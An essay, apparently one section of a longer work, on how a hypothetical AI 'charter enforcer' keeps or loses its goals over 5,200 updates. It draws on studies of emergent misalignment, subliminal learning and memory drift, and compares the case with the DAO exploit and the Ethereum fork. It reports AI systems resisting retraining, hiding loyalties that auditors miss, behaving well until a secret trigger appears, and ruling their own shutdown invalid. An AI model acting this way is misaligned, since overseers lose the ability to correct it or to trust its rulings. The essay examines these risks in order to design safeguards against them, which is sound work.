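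Those models are now old, but Shao and colleagues saw similar declines in newer ones that generated their own training material. In one method, a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. The researchers trained two small models this way for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so comparing each version with the one from ten steps earlier might have shown very little. In another test, an agent that operates a computer at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training itself on tasks it had recently failed, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

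### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model had apparently learned from the assistant's implied bad intent.

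*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a stronger effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Training the model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers had already found a pattern in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty. When they pushed the retrained model's activity towards this pattern, its score on an honesty test rose above the original model's, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 21 and 24 per cent. This is modest evidence that parts of a model's values can be located and can survive retraining, though it is still far from a values file.

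The damage is also uneven, which makes it easy to miss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some test questions revealed much more misalignment than others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. If this holds for other kinds of training, the state's examiners could look for the most vulnerable cases before each update.

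An update can pass on a bad trait even if its training data contains no bad examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent afterwards. Misalignment could also pass through data that looked harmless. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared the same base model, the version from which developers train more specialised ones. When the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Nature Asia reported that the mechanism remained unclear and that the traits studied were simple.

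If the charter state trains each new version of the enforcer on the previous version's rulings, the obvious source of examples, a loyalty or a prejudice could pass from one version to the next. Because all versions would share a base model, this could happen through rulings on routine licensing disputes, even if examiners removed every suspicious ruling. The same mechanism might help preserve the founders' goals, but nobody has shown that it works for anything as complicated as a charter. The state could avoid passing on unwanted traits this way by training on rulings from an unrelated model or from human judges, but the enforcer might then learn their goals instead.

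### Drift through notes

Leaving the weights unchanged avoids all of these effects, but the system can still drift. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through a set of programming tasks three times and save the strategies it used. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent before this to 54.4 per cent with the saved strategies in its input. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

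They also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback on each action. In more than 60 per cent of the test cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had scored well before, to the detriment of the user or the business. A medical agent whose records showed high scores for reassurance suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. If the enforcer's notes recorded which rulings drew no complaint from a ministry, the enforcer might learn to favour ministries.

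*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this happens. An agent saves the episodes that received good feedback, later retrieves those most similar to the new case, and imitates them. Nothing in the process checks whether the feedback rewarded the right thing. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for such memory effects, reports that unsafe behaviour fell substantially when the researchers removed the accumulated memory. Resetting the enforcer would therefore probably undo this kind of drift, but it would also erase any useful experience in the notes.

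### Drift during long tasks

Arike and colleagues tried to find out why agents drift as a task gets longer. In their *Technical Report*, agents first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to their main one. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead kept the incoming messages and replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the length of the record. They concluded that agents tend to continue their earlier pattern of behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

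A goal from training can also override one in the prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents an explicit rule and 12 tasks, and put arguments against the rule in code comments. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security, the model hardly drifted. The agents drifted towards values they already had, so someone could manipulate them by appealing to those values. For example, an opponent of the charter enforcer might describe a coup as an urgent measure to protect public safety.

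An agent can also stick to a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to tell them to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. A version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched to minimising emissions. If the charter state lawfully amended its instructions, instances with long histories might keep enforcing the old ones.

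### Whether a system would protect its own goals

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently rational system would try to prevent changes to its goals, because it would judge any such change by the goals it already has. He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. By the agent's present standards that future would be terrible, so it would go to great lengths to prevent the change. Preserving its goals is therefore an instrumental aim, one that is useful for almost any final aim. If the argument applied to the charter enforcer, the enforcer would try to keep its own goals unchanged.

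Omohundro allowed that a system might change its goal if the goal referred to itself, if storing it used scarce resources, or if a different goal would help in a conflict, for example by making a threat believable. A more basic objection is that his argument assumes a system with a single clear goal, enough foresight to recognise a threat to it, and the means to prevent the change. Current models meet these conditions imperfectly at best. In the experiments above, the goals shifted as a side effect of learning something else, without any system weighing up a new goal and accepting it. A system that did not notice the shift could not have prevented it, even if it wanted to keep its goal.

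Researchers have also found some evidence that models may resist retraining that would change their values.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that this tendency would by default lock in a powerful AI system's values. They consider this dangerous because even good values would need correcting as people learned more about the world. They therefore want a corrigible system, one that accepts legitimate corrections while its goals stay stable as it improves itself. They also warn that goals may be reinterpreted during an update or by a successor. In the charter state, the enforcer would have to distinguish the founders' lawful changes from a usurper's and accept only the founders'. Signatures can show that the authorised key holders approved a change, but not that they did so freely.

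### Proving that a successor is safe

If the enforcer helps to build its successor, it might require proof that the successor shares its goals. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this problem, in which a system takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. The system tries to build a successor that follows the same rule.

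An AI system that designs its successor cannot check every action of the successor in advance, because the successor will face situations that the first system has never met. The first system therefore has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the first system has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a falsehood. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, goes further by showing that such axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof from these axioms, it is true" only for statements that they can already prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

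A system can prove that axioms weaker than its own are sound. Let A₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let A₁ be A₀ plus the assumption that everything A₀ proves is true, and so on. A system that uses A₅ can approve a successor that uses A₄, which can approve one that uses A₃, but each generation loses an assumption. This may be acceptable for a term of known length. An enforcer replaced weekly for 100 years, for example, could start with 5,200 extra assumptions and finish with ordinary arithmetic. An institution meant to last indefinitely would eventually run out of assumptions.

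Later researchers relaxed the demand for certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and learns over time to trust its own later estimates. A more practical objection is that nobody builds advanced AI the way the obstacle assumes. Language models do not act on proofs, and nobody can state as a theorem that a ruling is safe. The obstacle rules out one kind of perfect guarantee, so the state has to rely on evidence, as engineers usually do.

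*Demonstrating Restraint*, which describes a chain of systems that each refuse to help build an unguaranteed successor, adds two practical difficulties. Anyone with a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse, so an outsider needs evidence that the model had the guarantee at approval and that nobody has altered it since. Attestation can show that the model is unaltered, but not that it had the guarantee to begin with. The outsider also has to know that no powerful AI system exists in secret, which may require monitoring large numbers of computers. Even if the enforcer refused to help, the state's engineers could build an unguaranteed successor with other tools, including software that the enforcer had written for an innocent purpose.

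### The risk over 5,200 updates

Weekly updates for 100 years make 5,200 updates. If each has a probability p of shifting the enforcer's goals without anyone noticing, and the updates are independent, the probability of at least one undetected shift is

1 − (1 − p)⁵²⁰⁰.

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one shift over the century is 99.4 per cent, and the state should expect about five shifts. The chance passes 50 per cent after about 13 years. If p is one in a million, the chance over the century falls to 0.5 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, p has to be below about one in 520,000.

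| Chance of an undetected shift per update | Yearly updates | Monthly updates | Weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 70% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 11% | 41% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A yearly update has to teach the model a year's worth of changes and may be more likely to shift its goals than a weekly one, so rare updates may not be as much safer as they look in the table. If the risk depended only on how much the model learned, updating less often would not reduce it. The assumption that updates are independent is also doubtful, because after an unnoticed shift every later version starts from the altered model, whose rulings may enter the next round of training.

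Showing that p is small enough would be extremely hard. By the rule of three, the state would need 3,000 sound updates in a row to be 95 per cent confident that p was below one in 1,000. At one update a week, this would take about 58 years, and showing that p was below one in a million would take nearly 58,000 years.

Existing experiments are far too small to help. In Arike and colleagues' tests, the best agent never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs that required it to return to its original goal. Even if the runs were independent, the result shows only that the rate of such purchases was below about 1.25 per cent in that simulation. The same agent sometimes failed to sell the wrong shares it held, which Menon and colleagues would count as drift.

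The state could gather evidence faster by rehearsing updates on copies of the model. For example, it could simulate whole centuries, with 5,200 updates in each. If 300 simulated centuries all ended with the goals intact, the risk for a real century would probably be below 1 per cent. The simulations would require 1.56 million rounds of training and testing, and the training data would have to resemble cases that nobody has seen yet.

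A deeper problem with these rehearsals is that a sound update looks exactly like one with a shift that the tests missed. The state can measure the tests separately by having examiners train copies with known faults, such as a slight bias towards one ministry, and give them to colleagues who do not know which copies are faulty. If the colleagues found all 3,000 planted faults, the tests would probably miss fewer than one in 1,000 faults of that kind. If one update in 1,000 caused such a fault, p would then be below about one in a million. But this figure covers only faults that the examiners thought of planting. Lamerton and Roger planted secret loyalties that were almost impossible for auditors to find without knowing whom the loyalties favoured.

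Slow drift needs a different check, because each update may change too few rulings to notice. Suppose each weekly update changes one ruling in 100,000 for the worse. After 5,200 updates, as many as 5 per cent of rulings could be wrong, or about 52,000 a day. As with new generations of chips, the state could catch this by comparing every version with the original on the same three million cases. But the state updates the enforcer in order to change some rulings, so examiners would have to sort the differences into improvements and drift. If 5 per cent of the answers differed, there would be about 150,000 to sort, and an examiner who settled 20 a day would need about 30 working years.

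## Choosing between fixed and adaptable designs

A frozen enforcer becomes outdated as the world changes and gives opponents a fixed target, while one that keeps learning may lose its goals in an update that passes every test. The charter state can choose either extreme or something in between, and four designs cover most of the options.

| Design | Who decides a case the charter did not foresee | What it preserves | How it fails |
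|---|---|---|---|
| Everything frozen | The original model, with new terms explained in the case file | The approved weights and every test result | Opponents reuse an exploit for decades, and the model's knowledge ages |
| Frozen judges over learning workers | Fresh copies of the original, which then instruct the workers | The original's reading of the charter, alongside current skills | A briefing misleads the judges, or an argument exploits a flaw they all share |
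| Rare amendments by many key holders | The model, until enough holders approve a change | The founders' procedure for making changes | One party captures the holders, or they cannot agree on an urgent repair |
| Free continual learning | Whatever the enforcer has become by then | Current knowledge | Goals drift, and no fixed standard remains to show it |

The state can also combine designs, for example by letting key holders amend the charter that frozen judges interpret. *AGI and Lock-in* works out the second design in the most detail.

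### Fresh judges and experienced workers

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution afraid of drift should give less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to systems that have hardly changed. They would store the institution's goal as a mind instead of a text. Nobody can work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought of a new technology, because they recorded too little of their thinking. Before an AI system was approved, it could spend a long time asking the founders how the charter applies to unusual cases, and the institution could restart that system whenever it needed an answer.

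For the charter enforcer, the scheme would work like this:

1. When a hard case arrives, the state starts several copies of the approved model from scratch. None of them has had a chance to drift.
2. It briefs each copy on the facts needed to judge the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order each time. The copies can also advise on what later copies should read.
3. The copies rule separately, then compare their rulings and discuss the differences.
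4. The state passes the result to the workers, the learning instances that handle ordinary cases. It tests whether each worker can predict what the judges would say, and whether it tries to act accordingly.
5. The state resets the workers to a well-tested state as often as their jobs allow. Workers that need long experience have supervisors with less of it, who check the results without studying the same material as deeply.
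6. If some argument keeps dividing the judges, the state picks an option that is certainly not disastrous and keeps the argument away from them in future.

Three results of the comparison would suggest drift. A well-informed copy might plainly contradict the original's stated values. A less-informed copy, given a short but accurate summary of the other copy's reasoning, might be sure that the other copy had broken a rule. Or the rulings might depend on something the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as which argument they read first.

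If each worker interpreted the charter for itself, the hundred instances could slowly acquire different values and end up in conflict. With central judges, the state can devote many resources to getting each interpretation right, and workers have a reason to consult them about unfamiliar cases. But central judges are also a single point of failure, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose running several sources of interpretation and settling their disagreements before anyone applies the result.

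Frequent resets help a great deal if drift is random. Suppose a worker has a one in 10,000 chance of drifting on any given day. If the state reset its workers once a year, on average about 1.8 per cent of them would have drifted, and those workers would issue about 18,000 of the day's million rulings. With daily resets, drifted workers would issue about 50.

Tests could miss a disloyal worker that behaves well until it receives an input the testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes supervising a worker closely whenever such an input appears, or reading its internal computations. The paper considers it more likely than not, though with significant uncertainty, that a determined institution could eventually build AI transparent enough for this. It also warns that constantly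 resetting AI systems would raise severe ethical problems if they have interests of their own.

### A suspended pass

Suppose the charter forbids the police to detain anyone for more than 48 hours without a judge's order. In the charter's sixtieth year, almost everyone travels in driverless cars and opens doors with an electronic pass. The police suspend a suspect's pass for ten days. Nobody has locked her up, but she cannot use a vehicle or enter most buildings, and she complains to the enforcer. The founders never imagined such a pass, and "detain" might or might not cover the suspension.

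The state starts 30 fresh copies. Since copies with identical briefings would mostly give identical answers, it writes 30 different briefings. Ten begin with the police's account, ten with the suspect's, and ten with a technical description of the pass. Nine of the ten copies that read the suspect's account first find that the police detained her, as do six of those that read the technical description first and one of those that read the police's account first.

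She would win a simple vote by 16 to 14, but that result would hide the influence of the order. If the order made no difference, two groups of ten would differ by this much only about one time in 1,000. So the state asks the copies to criticise the briefings. Some point out that the police didn't mention that food shops also require a pass. Others object that the suspect's account calls the suspension "house arrest", which assumes the answer. The state corrects both faults and briefs 30 new copies, again in different orders. This time 27 find that the police detained her, with no clear difference between the groups.

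The enforcer rules that the police need a judge's order to suspend a pass for more than 48 hours. The state then tests the workers on related cases, such as a pass that works only in one district. If the second round had also split, the state could have required a judge's order anyway until the key holders amended the charter. That would have inconvenienced the police but done little harm. During an attempted coup, there might be no option that does so little harm.

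This procedure would take too much labour for routine use. If the state sent one case in 1,000 to 30 judges, and each judge took ten times as long as a worker, the judges would use 30 per cent of the enforcer's capacity. At one case in 10,000, they would use 3 per cent.

The workers also choose which cases to refer, and a worker with a narrow idea of detention might treat the suspended pass as routine, so the state would also have to send the judges some cases at random. If workers were misjudging 1,000 cases a day, a random sample of 100 rulings a day would have an even chance of including one of them after about a week.

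### When the briefings mislead

Reordering the evidence does not help if every briefing omits the same fact. In the example, at least one briefing mentioned the food shops, so the copies had that information. If the police controlled all the records on passes, the 30 judges could all agree and still be wrong. The same could happen if drifted workers wrote the briefings, because the judges would depend on the systems they were meant to check.

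Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly address this by involving the copies in deciding what other copies should read. They also suggest having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed copy reject a ruling. They claim this could greatly reduce the arbitrariness, but not necessarily remove it. The charter state could go further by letting each side in a case write its own briefing, as courts do, and consult the original records.

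Judges also need more briefing as time passes. A judge in the second year needs to learn almost nothing about the world, but one in the ninetieth year may need to learn how people travel, work and pay for things. By the time it has read enough to understand the case, its reading may have changed how it understands the charter. The scheme therefore protects less well against drift as the world changes.

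### A flaw that every judge shares

One reader of *AGI and Lock-in* described a civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. An AI system then finds a convincing argument for a new method that supposedly produces pleasure with half the resources. The argument relies on a reasoning flaw common to the civilisation's AI systems, and the method produces something other than pleasure.

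Fresh copies would not catch this, because the flaw is in the original. Thirty judges with different briefings would all find the argument convincing, and their agreement would look just like the agreement about the suspended pass. A narrower goal, such as producing one specific kind of pleasure, might not help either, because the founders might have chosen a poor kind, and another bad argument could still mislead the AI about how to get more of it.

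One of the paper's authors broadly agreed that it would remain an open question whether such reasoning was correct. The author suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it, and guessed that a competent civilisation that cared about getting the answer right would probably succeed. This may be true of a civilisation with unlimited time, but the charter state would have to settle cases within days, using reviewers that tend to make the same mistakes, as the studies of correlated errors found. Adding human reviewers would probably make the review more independent than adding another AI model.

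### The price of avoiding hard questions

An institution can also protect its goals by refusing to consider anything that might change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe several degrees of this. The institution could design weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them from the other systems. It could stop all reasoning that might plausibly change its values, which would mean halting progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological and social change, so that it never faced a dilemma it had not considered in advance. Its AI systems would then have little left to learn, so learning could hardly change their goals.

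This is one reason the authors are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. But a civilisation that stopped inventing too early could not leave Earth before the ageing sun made it uninhabitable, in perhaps one or two billion years. The authors also think institutions that kept thinking might all arrive at similar values, in which case only those that refused to think could preserve very different ones.

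The reader with the pleasure example also argued that if the only workable kind of lock-in destroyed 99 per cent of the value the universe could have had, this would matter more than whether lock-in was feasible. The reader also doubted that an institution could stop philosophy but continue with technology, since deciding how to use a new technology safely raises philosophical questions. An author replied that an extremely cautious institution could give most AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea.

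The reply is enough to support a claim about what is possible, but the charter state would also face the consequences of its choice. To avoid the case of the suspended pass by halting change, it would have had to ban electronic passes and perhaps driverless cars. Its neighbours would have gone on developing both, along with new weapons, and only an institution that dominated the world could have stopped everyone else from doing so.

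### The DAO

In 2016, a fixed set of rules on a computer network called Ethereum had to handle a case its founders had not foreseen. Thousands of computers in the network keep identical copies of one record and run the same programs on it. Users pay with a currency called ether and can publish smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out according to code that normally nobody can change after publication.

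The DAO was a smart contract that served as an investment fund without a manager. Investors would vote on projects, and the code would carry out their decisions. According to Crypto Valley Journal, it raised about $150 million, or about 14 per cent of all ether, from over 11,000 investors. Wall (2016), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, notes that its code was advertised as "immutable, unstoppable, and irrefutable". Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* (2016) reproduces the terms on its website, under which the code set the fund's rules and no other document could modify them.

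Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, and two colleagues warned investors in May 2016 not to use the DAO. Three weeks later, on 17 June, an attacker began to drain it. Sirer (2026) explains in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* that the code worked like a cash machine that pays out money before it updates the customer's balance. During each payment, the attacker's program requested the money again while the old balance still applied. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million to $70 million.

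Every computer in the network had run the code correctly and agreed on the result, and a hash of the program would have matched the published version. Financial Cryptography, a blog, quotes a letter from someone who claimed to be the attacker and called the method an "explicitly coded feature" that the contract's terms allowed. Nobody has proved who wrote the letter, but its argument was serious because the terms did say that the code was the whole agreement.

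The contract gave people time to respond. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about another 27 days. He described a proposed change to the network's software that would block any transaction moving the stolen money. According to Lemmerman, critics showed on 28 June that this change would create a new security weakness. The remaining choices were to do nothing or to make a "hard fork", a change to the rules that would move the money back.

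Lemmerman describes the dispute as one between the code's intention and its wording, much like those that courts settle. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum blog, that "no decision is the right one" and left the choice to the community. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that 87 per cent supported the fork in a poll of ether holders.

Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) says that the change on 20 July moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could recover it. This included the stolen money and funds that friendly hackers had removed for safekeeping. About 85 per cent of miners, who run the computers that extend the record, adopted the change, while others kept the original rules. Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) explains that everyone who had owned ether before the change now owned it on both versions.

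The unchanged version, Ethereum Classic, still exists and preserves the original record, but most people stopped relying on it. Sirer puts its value at far less than 1 per cent of Ethereum's. People could likewise abandon the charter enforcer if one ruling outraged enough of the country. But the state could not split as neatly as Ethereum did, because two enforcers would give orders to the same police.

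Wall observes that ordinary contracts leave gaps on purpose, because foreseeing every event costs too much. The parties expect to renegotiate or go to court when something unexpected happens. The DAO had no comparable procedure, so the decision fell to the network's users. Wall warns that people in that position may follow their own commercial interests, and many Ethereum users owned shares in The DAO.

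This raised the question, discussed in *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, 2018), of whether changes to such systems should come from inside or outside, and whether the systems should include a way to change their own governance. For the charter state, amendment by key holders is a change from inside. If the founders removed that option, a crisis like The DAO's would probably still bring a change, but whoever controlled the police and the buildings would decide it.

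### Contracts that can change

Many smart contracts now use a proxy, a contract that holds the money and data at a fixed address but takes its rules from a second contract. If the proxy's owner can replace the second contract, they can change the rules without changing the address.

*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) examined all 50 million contracts on Ethereum as of September 2022 and found that 14.2 per cent were proxies. People used proxies more actively than other contracts, and their use was rising. The share of upgradeable contracts could be much lower, because many proxies are cheap copies that always forward calls to the same contract.

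Upgrades let developers repair a fault like The DAO's, but whoever holds the owner's key can also replace the rules with dishonest ones. Even an honest owner can make a mistake. In August 2022, a routine upgrade to Nomad, a service for moving money between blockchains, made its contract accept fraudulent withdrawals, and people took about $190 million within hours.

Sharing code without being able to replace it can be just as dangerous. In November 2017 a user destroyed, apparently by accident, a contract that hundreds of wallets from the company Parity depended on. The wallets had no way to switch to another copy, so more than 500,000 ether became inaccessible. A proposal to restore the money through another change to Ethereum's rules never took effect.

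The enforcer's change key carries the same risks, and an inspector who checked only the enforcer's equivalent of an address would not notice an upgrade. In his post on the day of the attack, Buterin advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract until they had more experience with such bugs, unless the community could easily correct the contract. The charter state could similarly give the enforcer minor rulings first and more power as its record grew.

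### Designs meant to end

The state could also give the enforcer an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could choose its own. James Madison replied that frequent revision would encourage factions, and that a government that had to be renewed might lapse and leave nobody in charge. Both points apply to the enforcer, and a coup would be easiest on the day its authority ran out.

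Expiry dates also tend to become formalities. The US Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. New York has a gentler method. Every 20 years, voters decide whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, and the existing one stays in force if they refuse, as they did in 1997 and 2017.

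Suppose the charter state has to renew the enforcer every 20 years, which means four renewals in a century. If voters had a 95 per cent chance of renewing a sound enforcer each time, it would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting the century. If they had a 50 per cent chance of renewing a flawed one, its chance would be about 6 per cent. Renewal votes are valuable only if voters can tell a sound enforcer from a flawed one, and a flawed enforcer might rule that a vote against it was invalid. The expiry therefore has to work without the enforcer's cooperation. For example, the police could accept only rulings signed with keys whose certificates expire on the renewal date, and an independent body could control the new certificates.

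An institution could also start with a short term and extend it. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that founders need not accept all the drawbacks of stability at once or decide immediately what to make permanent. They could aim for a few decades of stability at first, then a few centuries as they became more confident. For the charter state, this approach would leave room for correction, but a series of small extensions could also make the enforcer permanent without anyone openly deciding to do so.

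A small nonprofit that studies lock-in has proposed ways to make harmful lock-in less stable from the start. One is to add random noise to the weights while the system runs, so that it cannot keep its rules constant. The nonprofit acknowledges that this would probably make the system worse at everything, whereas the aim is to make an AI dictator bad at controlling people without making a self-driving car bad at steering. Noise would also change the system's rulings at random instead of improving them. Founders who wanted permanence would restore the weights from the approved file, so the noise would work only if someone else could require it.

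It also proposes a compulsory restart that returns the system to an earlier state or makes it learn again, which would interrupt the system's control and give others a chance to act. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend resets for the opposite reason, to keep an institution's goals constant. The effect depends on what survives the restart. If the charter state restarted the enforcer's instances one at a time and reloaded the shared records, the enforcer would continue as before. If the state stopped all hundred at once, deleted the precedents and let parliament choose what to reload, the enforcer would keep its original goals but lose its accumulated rulings.

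The nonprofit also suggests building systems to degrade or stop working after a set time. It concedes that a scheduled restart fails if the system can modify its own design, and that some of its proposals would not work against an AI far more capable than people. The charter enforcer could evade a shutdown without being that capable. It could rule that the shutdown breached the charter, and the engineers responsible for the switch would have to decide whether to obey the ruling.
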